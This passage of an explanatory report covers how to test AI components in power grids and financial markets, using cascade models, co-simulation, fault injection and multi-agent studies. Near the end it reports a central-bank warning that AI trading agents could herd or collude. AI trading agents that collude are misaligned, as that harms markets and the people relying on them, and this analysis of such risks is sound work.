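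Growing demand uses up margin and upgrades restore it, so the simulated grid settles close to the point at which large cascades become likely. An AI component that frees capacity may therefore not make a grid safer. For example, if a better forecaster frees 100 MW and the company uses it to postpone building a line, the grid may end up as close to its limits as before.

### Counting how failures multiply

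A *branching model* ignores the layout of the grid and counts failures. The *propagation factor*, *r*, is the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. One failure causes *r* more, those cause *r* squared, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the average total is:

```
1 + r + r^2 + r^3 + ... = 1 / (1 - r)
```

When *r* is 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of two, counting the first. When *r* is 0.9, the total is 10. The effect of a new component therefore depends heavily on the grid it joins. Raising *r* by 0.05 increases the total from 2 to about 2.2 in a grid where *r* was 0.5, but from 10 to 20 where it was 0.9. If *r* reaches 1, the formula gives no limit, and the cascade may continue until nearly everything has failed.

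Utilities already collect the data needed to estimate *r*. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) groups 10,942 automatic line outages, recorded over 14 years by a North American utility, into cascades and generations. A new cascade begins when at least an hour passes between successive outages, and a new generation begins within a cascade after a gap of more than a minute. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84% ended in the first generation.

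| Generation | Outages | Outages per outage in the generation before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | 7,911 | |
| 1 | 1,347 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 497 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 272 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 170 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 114 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 40 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 40 | 1.00 |

Dividing the 3,031 outages that came after generation 0 by all 10,942 gives an *r* of 0.28. With that value, the formula predicts about 1.4 outages in total for each initial one, which matches the records.

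The average is misleading, though, because propagation rises as a cascade continues, as the last column of the table shows. This is presumably because each loss weakens the grid. If *r* had stayed at 0.28, generation 10 would have contained about 0.02 outages, but the utility recorded 40. A constant *r* gives roughly the right total but almost entirely misses the long cascades, which do the most damage.

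Dobson (2018) used the same records in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* to model the number of generations in a cascade directly. The estimated chance that a cascade lasts 10 generations or more was 0.5% overall but 3.7% during storms. An assurer who applies the overall figure to a component that matters most in storms would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven.

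Some apparent propagation is also coincidence, because unrelated outages can happen within the same hour. When Dobson and colleagues gave the outages random times, the estimate of *r* fell to 0.08. They calculated that about 6% of the outages after the first in each cascade were independent.

Large cascades are rare, so estimating propagation during them takes time. Dobson suggests collecting about 1,000 cascades, which would take this utility roughly two years. If the grid's learned scheduler gets a new version every month, the records will mix about 24 versions, and no single version will have enough data for a separate estimate.

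An assurer also has to count failures in every layer. In an invented example, each power failure causes, on average, 0.5 more power failures and 0.3 communications failures, and each communications failure causes 0.5 more communications failures and 0.3 power failures. A team that looks only at the power network would estimate an average total of two failures. With both layers included, each failure causes 0.8 others, so the average total is five, with about three in the power network and two in communications.

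*Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found the same kind of error within a single power system. Analysing line outages, lost demand and isolated parts of the grid together showed the system to be closer to runaway failure than analysing any one of them alone did.

### Two networks that depend on each other

Branching models can count failures in two layers, but they don't show how the connections between the layers might produce a sudden collapse. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied this with a deliberately simple model. Every node in a power network depends on one node in a communications network, and the other way round:

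1. Remove some power nodes at random, together with the communications nodes that depend on them.
2. In the power network, keep only the largest group of nodes that are still connected, and remove the partners of all the others.
3. Do the same in the communications network, which may break up the power network further.
4. Repeat until nothing else fails.

Suppose each node has four connections on average, placed at random. In a single network of this kind, the large connected core shrinks gradually as nodes are lost and disappears when about 75% have gone. Two such networks that depend on each other collapse after losing only 39%. At that point, the working core drops suddenly from about 31% of the nodes to zero.

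This would alarm an assurer, because a system could look healthy until just before it failed. In a single network, having a few nodes with very many connections gives good protection against random failures. But in the model it makes two interdependent networks more fragile, because a highly connected power node may depend on a communications node with only one connection.

The main objection is that electrical failures don't spread like this. When a line fails, its current moves to parallel paths, which may be far away. In the utility records, only 17% of successive generations of failures were one step apart on the network, 60% were further apart, and in the rest the same line failed again. Half were more than 100 miles apart.

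In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) removed nodes from models of 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared a measure of lost connections with the size of the simulated blackout. The correlation was 0.48 across all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many disturbances that broke fewer than 10% of the connections between customers and generators still caused very large blackouts.

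The measures also identified different nodes to protect. In the blackout simulation, the most important nodes were those that carried the most power. Removing 10 of them cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for 10 random nodes. When measured by lost connections, the most important nodes were those with the most neighbours. A grid company that used only the connection measure could spend its money on the wrong substations.

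Simple models can still be useful. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) compared power-flow simulations with a simpler model of load on a network and found similar distributions of blackout sizes. The paper suggests that the laws of electrical flow matter less than the network's layout and the rules for when overloaded lines fail. This is compatible with the findings of Hines and colleagues, who also saw similar trends after averaging many simulations, but poor agreement on individual cases. The individual cases matter more to an assurer, who usually has to judge one component in one place.

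Later work also challenged the idea that more coupling is necessarily worse. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated the Polish power grid with a communications network that lets a control centre see overloads and order quick reductions in supply or demand. After removing 5% of the nodes at random, they varied how many grid nodes had a communications link:

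| What happens when equipment fails | Effect of adding more links |
|---|---|
| Communications equipment keeps running on batteries | The grid becomes more robust |
| Communications equipment may fail where customers lose power | The grid becomes more robust |
| A communications failure immediately shuts down the local generators and demand | The grid becomes less robust |

The links helped in the first two cases because the control centre used them to stop overloads from spreading. The Buldyrev model has no such control, so adding a link can only do harm. Korkali and colleagues consider the third case unrealistic for well-designed grids, but it is a useful warning about other systems. For example, a robotaxi that stops at a junction where the traffic lights are out, and waits to hear from remote staff, will block the street if communications are delayed.

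When systems share load, an intermediate number of links between them can be safest. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) used a simpler model of connected power grids, in which each grid can take some of the other's excess load. Adding a few connections reduced the chance of a large cascade in a grid by 70%, but with too many, more overloads spread from each grid to the other. The assurer therefore needs to know what each link carries and what the equipment on either side does when it breaks.

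### Unpaid debts and forced sales

In finance, a failure can spread through unpaid debts. The standard way to calculate this is *Eisenberg-Noe clearing*, named after the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe. Each firm pays whatever it can, up to what it owes:

```
payment = the smaller of (debts owed) and (own resources + payments received)
```

Suppose firm A owes B 100 and B owes C 80. B also has 30 of its own:

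| A pays B | B has in total | B pays C | C loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 130 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 | 90 | 80 | 0 |
| 40 | 70 | 70 | 10 |

B can absorb the first 50 of A's shortfall, and anything beyond that reaches C. If C also owes money to A, the losses can return to A. In that case, the analyst first assumes that everyone pays in full, then recalculates the payments until they stop changing.

The calculation needs a list of who owes what to whom, which often only a supervisor can assemble. Its basic form also makes the optimistic assumptions that bankruptcy costs nothing, so losses move from firm to firm without growing, and that the value of each firm's own resources stays fixed.

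A *fire sale* breaks the second assumption. When a firm has to sell an asset quickly, it pushes down the price, and every other firm holding it becomes poorer. In an invented example, each $100 million of sales lowers a bond's price by 1%, and firm X sells $200 million. Firm Y holds $1,000 million of the same bonds and owes $950 million. The price falls by 2%, so Y's bonds are worth $980 million and its cushion shrinks from $50 million to $30 million.

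Suppose Y's lenders require a cushion of at least 4% of its holdings. A cushion of $30 million can support only $750 million of bonds, so Y has to sell $230 million. This is more than X sold, so the next fall in price will be larger. Y never lent X anything, so a clearing model would contain no debt between them through which the trouble could spread.

With debts of only $900 million, Y would still have a cushion of $80 million, or about 8%, after the first fall and wouldn't need to sell. Most of the danger therefore comes from how much firms have borrowed. The effect on prices is the most uncertain number, because many of the usual buyers may disappear in a crisis.

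An AI trading program could change this result without changing anybody's debts. If the safer version of Y runs a program that sells a tenth of its bonds after a 2% fall, Y will sell $98 million of bonds without any lender asking it to. A model built only from balance sheets would not include this sale.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, which includes banks, technology companies and academics, has a workshop on how AI might change the way stress spreads through markets. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members asking about the effects of automation, speed and shared technology. Some doubted that AI poses a new kind of risk compared with older algorithmic trading. Others pointed out that AI systems can be less predictable and operate at a larger scale. The group mentioned scenario analysis and war games as ways to explore the problem, but this was an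 interim update with no estimates. The views are the members' own and don't indicate the Bank's policy.

### An AI component that reacts at every step

The simplest way to include an AI component in a cascade model is to treat it as a node that either works or fails. This suits questions such as what happens if the forecaster's computer loses power. It doesn't cover a component that keeps working and either worsens the cascade or stops it.

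To cover those cases, the analyst adds the component to the simulation loop as a decision rule. After each round, the simulation gives the component the information it would have at that moment, including any delays or missing readings. The component chooses an action, and the simulation applies it and recalculates the flows. The three lines show why this matters:

| Flow on each line before the failure | What the component does after one line fails | Flow on each survivor | Result |
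|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | Nothing | 90 MW | Both hold |
| 60 MW | Adds 30 MW because power is cheap | 105 MW | Both are overloaded |
| 70 MW | Nothing | 105 MW | Both are overloaded |
| 70 MW | Cuts 12 MW | 99 MW | Both hold |

The scheduler for 500,000 home chargers would need the same treatment. If a power station fails and the price jumps, the chargers pause, which helps the grid. If the price then drops back, they may all start again before the operator has restored its reserves. A model in which the scheduler could only work or fail would miss both effects.

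Recent research on learned controllers uses this method, though mostly to test whether AI can stop a cascade. Zhou and colleagues used *reinforcement learning* to train an agent, a program that chooses actions, through trial and error in a simulator. After each generation of failures, the agent could disconnect one line or do nothing. Disconnecting a line can help by stopping power from flowing along a path that would overload something else.

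Tests of the agent ran 1,000 cascades on each of two standard grid models, with 14 and 118 nodes. The agent reduced the overall risk score in both. In the larger grid, the number of failed lines clearly fell, but the amount of demand cut off fell only slightly.

The scoring explains much of this. The agent's score drops by about one point when the grid loses one more line, but by only half a point when half of all demand is cut off in one step. The scoring therefore rewards saving lines much more than keeping customers supplied. An assurer who saw only the total score could easily miss this, so the simulation should report harm to the public separately.

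The agent also needs time to act. Zhou and colleagues cite outage records in which generations were typically 10 to 20 minutes apart. The final collapse in Spain took less than 90 seconds, so an agent that depends on such gaps would not have had time to respond. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) describes another agent, tested on grids of the same two sizes, that can vary its actions continuously instead of choosing between separate options.

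In *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, Liu and Tian (2026) replayed 2,860 states of a simulated grid just after a failure, each under eight actions, such as reconnecting a line or shifting output between power stations. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the result came from the action. A neural network learned to predict the next five steps, and a controller used its predictions to choose the safest action, then repeated the process from the grid's new state.

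The controller did very well in 90 new simulations:

| | No action | Learned controller | Controller using the simulator's true results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs ending in total failure | 53.3% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Runs with a cascade | 51.1% | 7.8% | 6.7% |

It prevented total failure in 37 of the 48 runs that would otherwise have ended that way, and caused none in the 42 runs that would have survived without it. By the rule of three, zero failures in 42 runs is still consistent with a harm rate of up to about 7%.

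One example also shows that a controller can choose well with poor predictions. A line was carrying 180% of its limit. The controller predicted that the highest load would be 173% if it reconnected another line and 177% if it did nothing. Reconnecting the line actually cut the highest load to 87%. The controller succeeded because it ranked the options correctly, but an operator who read the predictions might have concluded that nothing would help.

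The test grid had only 14 substations and 20 lines, and the same simulator supplied both the training data and the test. Liu and Tian say their results don't yet establish how the controller would perform with larger grids, delayed communications, different protection settings or conditions unlike those in training. Like the two 2025 studies, theirs puts only one learned controller into the grid, so it can't show how several would interact.

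An assurer can use the same replay to look for harm. For example, the charging company could simulate the loss of a power station twice from the same state, once with its scheduler responding and once with the chargers' demand held constant. The difference between the two runs is the scheduler's effect. A similar comparison could estimate how much congestion the robotaxis added during the San Francisco blackout.

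### Comparing simulations with real cascades

A simulated cascade is only as accurate as the simulation's rules, so analysts need to compare the results with real events. Reproducing one famous blackout is weak evidence that the rules are right, because an analyst can adjust a model until it matches. Comparing the model with thousands of ordinary outages is a harder test, because it has to get small cascades right as well as large ones.

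Researchers have tested OPA in this way on a 1,553-node model of the western North American grid. Dobson and colleagues report that blackout sizes, the number of failed lines and the number of generations agreed well with historical data, but propagation in the later stages of a cascade did not. This mismatch matters because the later stages determine whether a small cascade becomes a large one.

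They then checked how far failures moved across the network from one generation to the next. After they adjusted for the different levels of detail in the two maps, the average distance was 4.5 steps in the simulation and 3.8 in the records. The simulation matched the records on long jumps but had too few failures close to the previous one. Dobson and colleagues suspect that OPA needs to represent protection equipment and parallel lines better. It also leaves out repeated failures of the same line, which made up 23% of the transitions between generations in the records.

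Based on this comparison, an assurer can use OPA's blackout sizes as reasonable evidence about the overall risk in that region. An assurer studying one learned relay would need to know which nearby line will fail next, and OPA's predictions of that are much weaker.

AI components are harder to check against history. Zhou and colleagues recommend calibrating their grid model with historical outage data, but those records predate their agent. A good match would support the model of the lines and relays without showing how the agent would behave. The assurer can give the component the recorded inputs from a real disturbance and see what it would have done, but this tests only its first action, because the recorded inputs don't change in response.

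Limits that don't depend on the most doubtful rule are therefore useful, because the assurer can defend them without knowing which rule is right. With 210 MW on the three lines, the chance of a collapse after one failure ranges from 19% to 100%, depending on how the simulation disconnects lines and when it stops. If the total stays below 180 MW, losing one line causes no overload under any of the rules described here, even the one that counts a line as overloaded at 90%.

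## Testing the components together

The charging company's price swings should start to grow at about 455,000 homes, but this calculation depends on estimates of how strongly the scheduler and the market respond to each other. An *interaction test* runs two or more components together, so that each one's outputs change the others' inputs. It can show whether the estimates are right and whether something else goes wrong first.

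| Method | What is real | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-simulation | Often only the component's software | Feedback between layers | Anything the simulators leave out |
| Hardware in the loop | One or a few devices as well | Real delays, settings and defaults | Differences among thousands of devices |
| Agent-based market simulation | Sometimes the trading software | Herding, feedback and forced sales | How real traders behave in a crisis |
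| Parallel running without authority | Live inputs | Components that choose the same action at the same time | Any reaction to those actions |
| Staged deployment | Everything, on a small scale | Reactions of real neighbours | Effects that appear only on a larger scale |
| Sector exercise | Firms' own plans and judgement | Firms with mistaken expectations of each other | Very fast reactions |

Realism and cost broadly increase down the table, although a simulated market can cost less than a laboratory full of equipment.

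### Linking simulators

Specialists have long used separate simulators for power flows, markets, phone networks and road traffic. *Co-simulation* links them while they run, so that results from one become inputs to another. US national laboratories developed HELICS, an open-source program for co-simulation. It passes values between the simulators and keeps their clocks in step. HELICS lets each simulator advance to its next point in simulated time once no other simulator can still send it a message for an earlier time.

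The charging company could run its actual scheduler with a market simulator and a grid simulator:

1. The market simulator sends the scheduler a price.
2. The scheduler decides how many chargers to run.
3. The grid simulator calculates the resulting flows and voltages.
4. The market simulator calculates a new price from the new demand, and the cycle repeats.

Unlike a run on recorded prices, this would reveal the growing swings with 500,000 homes.

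Testers have to choose how often the simulators exchange values. A simulated day takes 288 exchanges if they happen every five minutes, compared with 86,400 if they happen every second. But with five-minute exchanges, testers can't tell whether the chargers all start in the same second or gradually over the five minutes.

### Adding real equipment

In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, engineers connect a real device to a simulator that runs in real time. To test a charger, for example, they use an amplifier to supply the voltage the simulator calculates. They measure the current the charger draws and send the measurement to the simulator, which uses it to calculate the next voltage.

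This exposes details that a model of the charger might omit, such as a factory setting or a half-second delay. It could also have helped with the data centres in Virginia. If engineers had applied the same series of voltage dips to a real backup supply, they would have seen it switch over after the third, even without knowing about the counting rule.

A laboratory rarely has room for more than a few devices, so engineers multiply the measured response. This assumes that the other devices behave in the same way. If 10% of the 500,000 chargers have older software that restarts them immediately after a power cut, those chargers could add 350 MW of demand that a test of the newer software wouldn't reveal.

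### Simulating a market of traders

In an *agent-based* market simulation, each trader, or agent, has money, holdings and a way of making decisions. A simulated exchange matches the agents' orders, and the trades determine the price. A firm can put its own trading program into this market and see how the price responds to the program's orders, which it can't do by testing the program on last year's prices.

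The hard part of simulating a market is making the other traders realistic. *TraderTalk* (2024), a study of whether language models can imitate people negotiating trades, notes that researchers haven't agreed on how to calibrate simulated agents.

Matching a simulation to ordinary market data may not show that it is realistic enough for testing. Suppose two simulated markets both reproduce a year of normal prices. In the first, large investors start buying whenever prices fall by 5%, and in the second they stay away. If prices never fell by 5% that year, the data can't show which market is more realistic. A trading program could then pass its test in the first market but cause a crash in the second.

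### Giving the component authority in steps

When several companies run their components on live data without giving them control, they can find out what the components would do together. Suppose three charging companies each control 1,200 MW and send their schedulers' proposed start times to the grid operator for a month. If all three choose 2 am on 20 of the 30 nights, the operator learns that they could add 3,600 MW together, which is more than the 3,000 MW reserve. The test doesn't put the grid at risk, because the proposed schedules aren't carried out. But this also means they don't affect the price, so the operator still doesn't know how the schedulers would respond to the price changes they would cause.

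In a *staged deployment*, the component gets real authority a little at a time. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes an early stage, in which Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) and Microsoft had AI agents negotiate the price of a US government bond trade. Microsoft told its agent which terms were acceptable, BNY limited what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and people approved the result.

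The trade showed that two agents could reach an agreement within those limits. It provided no evidence about how hundreds of agents would negotiate during a crisis. BNY plans further tests as it extends the system to other kinds of deals.

Each stage is more informative if the operator measures how close the system is to trouble, as well as checking that nothing has gone wrong. The charging company could record how quickly a $1 error in the price fades:

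| Homes | Size of each swing compared with the one before | Size after five swings |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.22 | Less than 1 cent |
| 200,000 | 0.44 | 2 cents |
| 400,000 | 0.88 | 53 cents |
| 500,000 | 1.10 | $1.61 |

The swings fade in each of the first three stages, so a company that checked only whether they faded would approve the move to 500,000 homes. But the ratio rises by 0.22 for every 100,000 homes, and the company could have worked out from the first two stages that the ratio would reach 1 at about 455,000 homes. It would reach 1 sooner if rival schedulers followed the same price.

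### Asking the firms what they would do

Regulators can also test a whole sector by asking many firms how they would respond to the same imaginary crisis. The Bank of England (2024) did this in its system-wide exploratory scenario, which the Bank describes as the first exercise of its kind in the world. The exercise examined market behaviour in general rather than AI.

About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. The Bank gave them ten business days of worsening news, including the collapse of a hedge fund, and prices for about 40 market measures. It then ran the exercise in two rounds:

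1. Each firm calculated its losses and said what it would buy, sell or borrow. The Bank added up the answers and compared what the firms expected of each other.
2. The Bank changed the scenario to reflect those answers, making corporate bonds fall further and loans harder to get. It then asked the firms what they would do differently.

The firms' first answers therefore changed the conditions they faced in the second round, just as a component's outputs do in an interaction test.

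Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover possible losses on existing trades. Many expected to borrow more through *repo*, a type of short-term loan secured on bonds. The banks generally didn't plan to lend more, and some might not have renewed existing loans. Checking a firm's plan without comparing it with its lender's could miss this conflict.

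The market for UK government bonds coped, partly because funds had built up larger buffers after earlier crises. But after a few more sales, the banks would have stopped buying. The market for sterling corporate bonds did worse, with a "jump to illiquidity", meaning firms wanted to sell much faster than anyone was willing to buy.

The Bank calls the results hypothetical. They depended on what the firms held on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were lending more than they borrowed in the repo market for government bonds. During 2024, the funds became large borrowers. Most participants were large firms, and the two-week scenario was too short to test how banks would cope with heavy losses on ordinary loans.

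Two rounds also repeat the feedback loop only twice, which can show that selling makes prices worse but not necessarily where prices would settle. More rounds would take even longer, and the exercise already took 17 months from its launch to the final report.

An exercise with AI components would need a different procedure, because a fund manager can describe reasonably well what its staff would do after a 5% fall in prices but may have little idea what a learned trading model would do. The firm would have to run the model on the scenario, and the Bank would have to update the prices to reflect all the models' orders. The exercise would also need many more rounds, because trading software can react thousands of times a day.

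The Bank of England may go in this direction. Breeden told MPs in April 2026 that the Bank was studying AI scenarios to inform its wider stress tests, including system-wide exercises, and was working to add them to its cyber and operational tests. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector.

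### Choosing the cases

Joint tests cannot cover every way that things can go wrong. Suppose the charging company lists ten factors that can each be on or off, such as a lost price feed, cold weather, a rival that follows the same price and a failed power station. Testing all 1,024 (2^10) combinations at an hour each would take about six weeks.

*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering every combination of a few factors instead of every combination of all ten. With three factors, four tests are enough to cover every pair:

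| Test | Price feed | Weather | Rival scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | Mild | Absent |
| 2 | Working | Cold | Present |
| 3 | Lost | Mild | Present |
| 4 | Lost | Cold | Absent |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. If a lost feed and a rival together cause trouble, test 3 will reveal it. But no test combines a lost feed, cold weather and a rival, so the tester would miss a hazard that needs all three.

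The US standards agency NIST has published a set of 13 tests for a system with ten factors, each with two possible values. The set covers every combination of values for any three factors. There are 120 ways to choose three factors from ten, and each group of three has eight possible combinations of values, which makes 960 to cover. Thirteen tests can cover them all because each test covers 120 combinations, one for each group of three.

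The method works well when a fault depends on only a few factors, as most software faults seem to. It covers groups of four factors less completely. These groups have 3,360 possible settings, and 13 tests can cover at most 2,730 of them, so at least 630 are never tested.

On/off factors also leave out timing. The data centres in Virginia switched to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute. A tester could turn on a factor called "repeated dips", space three dips 40 seconds apart and see no response, because the three would span 80 seconds. Order can matter too, and five events can happen in 120 orders.

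Scale causes a similar problem. If the factor "number of homes" has the values 1,000 and 100,000, all 13 tests will take place far below the point at which the price becomes unstable. The company should choose values on either side of each limit it has calculated, such as 450,000 and 460,000 homes for the growing swings. It can then repeat the 13 tests for each combination of five fleet sizes and six timings. This takes 390 runs, still far fewer than 1,024, and is much more likely to find the known kinds of trouble.

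### Breaking the connections on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault to see how the system responds. For joint tests, the most useful faults are often in the connections between components. Testers can delay a message, drop it, send it twice or keep repeating an old value. A component that stops is usually easy to notice, but one that keeps working with an old price may cause trouble for hours.

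In an invented example, a learned controller uses batteries to correct a shortage of 100 MW. Every minute, it changes the batteries' output by 1.2 times the shortage it reads. A negative number means there is now too much power:

| Minute | Shortage with fresh readings | Shortage with readings one minute old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| 1 | -20 MW | 100 MW |
| 2 | 4 MW | -20 MW |
| 3 | -1 MW | -140 MW |
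| 4 | 0 MW | -116 MW |
| 5 | 0 MW | 52 MW |
| 6 | 0 MW | 191 MW |

With fresh readings, the controller almost eliminates the shortage in three minutes. If the readings arrive a minute late, it keeps correcting a shortage that has already changed, and the swings grow. The controller and the batteries both work as designed, so testers would find this problem only by delaying the message between them.

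A co-simulation can produce the same swings by accident if its simulators pass each value one step late. Testers can check for this by repeating the run with steps half as long. If the swings shrink or disappear, the simulation probably caused at least some of them.

Fault injection would also suit a robotaxi fleet. Testers could simulate several hundred cars at dark junctions and slow down the answers from remote staff until an ambulance had to wait more than two minutes. This would show how much delay the fleet could tolerate.

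### Varying how many operators use the same AI

Many tests include only one copy of the AI component, although the danger may depend on the number of copies. Suppose ten companies each control 350 MW of chargers, and only those using the same scheduler start charging at the same time. A reserve of 3,000 MW can cover the 2,800 MW added at once if eight companies share a scheduler, but not the 3,150 MW added if nine do. A test with one, three or five companies sharing the scheduler would miss this problem.

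The most direct study of this question for power grids is RAND's *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025). It adapts a grid model that other researchers published in 2020. The players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much electricity their customers use. Generators benefit from low costs, and aggregators benefit when their customers use more. All of them lose if supply and demand don't match.

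At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to change its decision. If a simulated network fault has cut the operator off, it keeps its old decision. Otherwise, it chooses according to this rule:

```
chance of choosing an action =
    exp(T x payoff of that action)
    / sum of exp(T x payoff) over all available actions
```

The operator usually picks an action with a high payoff but sometimes picks a bad one. A larger *T* makes bad choices rarer. For example, if *T* is 1 and the three available actions have payoffs of 0, -1 and -5, the operator chooses them about 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, the operator would pick the worst action about five times.

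In the main experiment, an AI-enabled operator could choose any action, while other operators could choose only actions close to their current one. Tapia and colleagues reasoned that people find it hard to evaluate every option and may avoid large changes. They tested one, three, six, ten and twelve AI-enabled operators of each type, as well as six of only one type, and ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

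With few adopters, total welfare rose steadily towards the best state. With only one of each type, it rose slowly. With many adopters, it rose much faster, but more runs later fell into a worse state and tended to stay there.

The falls began when an AI-enabled operator made a large, bad move. The next operator often didn't correct it, perhaps because that operator was the wrong type, could change its output only slightly, or made another bad choice. An operator limited to small changes could do little damage with one mistake, and others could easily compensate. Having enough of these operators seems to have kept the system stable.

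Tapia and colleagues then limited the AI-enabled operators to nearby actions too. This removed the drift, but at a cost:

| Outcome | Approximate welfare score |
|---|---|
| Few AI-enabled operators, free to choose any action | -15,000 |
| AI-enabled operators limited to nearby actions | -970,000 |
| The worse stable state | -4,500,000 |

With the limit, the outcome was about a fifth of the way from the best result to the worse state. A somewhat wider limit might have brought it closer to the best result, but the study didn't test one.

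It separately tested giving AI-enabled operators three other advantages: making decisions more often, losing their connection less often and choosing the best action more reliably. None of these caused the same drift, so the danger in this model came from the range of actions available to the operators rather than their speed.

The study is a working paper without formal peer review, and it uses a single model. The model doesn't include overloaded lines, so it can't produce the kind of cascade that power-flow simulations calculate. It also doesn't contain a trained AI system. The AI-enabled operators follow the same formula as everyone else, with a longer list of actions.

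Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results. Their version had the same stable state at about -4.5 million, but it also had a better state near zero that the original researchers hadn't reported. Some runs left the better state even before the operators were split into two groups. At that stage, every operator could choose any action, so the runs effectively tested full adoption. These departures fit the explanation about wide choices, but they also mean the drift could come from RAND's implementation of the model.

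The paper also leaves unclear exactly when adoption becomes dangerous. One graph shows good, fairly stable results, but the paper describes it as showing three adopters of each type in one passage and six in another. The results support testing several levels of adoption, but not setting a limit for a real grid.

Fifty runs per level may also be too few to detect rare bad outcomes. Even if none of the 50 runs has one, the true probability could still be as high as about 6%.

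### Trading agents and herding

The Bank of England is studying whether investment firms that use the same few language models might make similar trades at the same time. To find out, it is building a simulated market with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a comparison between portfolio managers that follow fixed rules and others that use language models.

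Under controlled conditions, both kinds of manager will decide how to divide money between investments. The researchers want to know how the language models interpret information, how they respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. A poster for BIS's *Project Logos* also lists the aims of studying whether the agents amplify stress and testing ways to change their behaviour.

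Breeden (2026) explained in *Agents of change* that the experiments should show which features of an agent's design cause herding. For instance, researchers could give ten agents the same bad news and count how many sell. They could then repeat the test, changing only the models, the instructions or the data each time. If nine agents sell when they share a model but only five sell when they don't, the shared model is a likely cause.

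The project could also explore whether agents' goals should consider the public interest, and whether markets need new safeguards such as kill switches. The project was still running in late November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), and the partners don't appear to have published any results. So far it offers a promising test design but no evidence about how strongly real agents herd.

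Business Quarter also reported an October survey of how much authority UK financial firms give their agents:

| What the agents may do | Firms using them |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures count firms, so they aren't comparable with those from the 2024 survey, which counted AI uses. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee still considers that firms make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions. But the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control groups of agents.

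Collusion is worth testing for as well as herding. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, had warned that trading agents could collude. As in the earlier simulations of learning traders, researchers would have to check the agents' profits as well as look for sudden falls in price.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

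The Bank's 2024 exercise had no pass mark because its purpose was to discover how firms would behave. An assurer deciding whether to approve a component needs a pass mark, and should write it down before the test. Otherwise, the assurer can easily dismiss a bad result by deciding that the case was unrealistic, and might also choose whichever measure looks good. If a component has no real effect and testers check 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an improvement by luck, the chance that at least one does is 64%.

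For the chargers, the company and the grid operator might agree on these criteria:

- The chargers never raise demand by more than 100 MW in a minute.
- Price swings shrink by at least half over three swings.
- No street transformer exceeds its limit.
- All three hold in each of 300 runs, with faults at random times.

The second criterion leaves some margin, because the company would fail the test and have to stop at about 360,000 homes, well before the swings could grow. Even with 400,000 homes, the swings fade, though after three swings they are still 68% of their original size.

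If all 300 runs pass, the failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound applies only to the simulator, under the range of conditions the testers chose. The failure rate on the real grid could be higher if the simulator is wrong.

An average score can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose, using scores from the RAND model, that 45 of 50 runs end at -15,000 and the other five end at -4.5 million. The average is about -464,000, which looks better than the -970,000 that the AI-enabled operators scored when limited to nearby actions. But one run in ten ends in a state from which the system may not recover. The criterion should therefore limit the number of runs that end in such a state, whatever the average.

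### How a joint test can mislead

Simulated neighbouring components are often more reliable than the real ones. Suppose a test in which the simulated solar farms stay connected shows that the chargers can add 2,500 MW of demand at once, which the 3,000 MW reserve can cover. In reality, the jump might lower the voltage enough to disconnect 600 MW of solar power, and the total shortage of 3,100 MW would exceed the reserve.

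Testers can check for this by simulating a past event. In July 2024, a line fault in Virginia led to the sudden loss of about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand. If a model of Virginia's grid doesn't reproduce that loss under the same fault, its data centres disconnect less readily than the real ones did, and testers should correct them before using the model to approve anything.

A mistake shared by several simulators is harder to find. Suppose the company runs its tests in two simulators and gets the same answer, but in both, 100 MW of extra demand raises the price by $1. If the true effect on a cold evening is $2, the swings start to grow at about 227,000 homes instead of 455,000. The company would be confident in the wrong limit because the simulators agreed. It would learn more by having another team estimate the price effect from different data.

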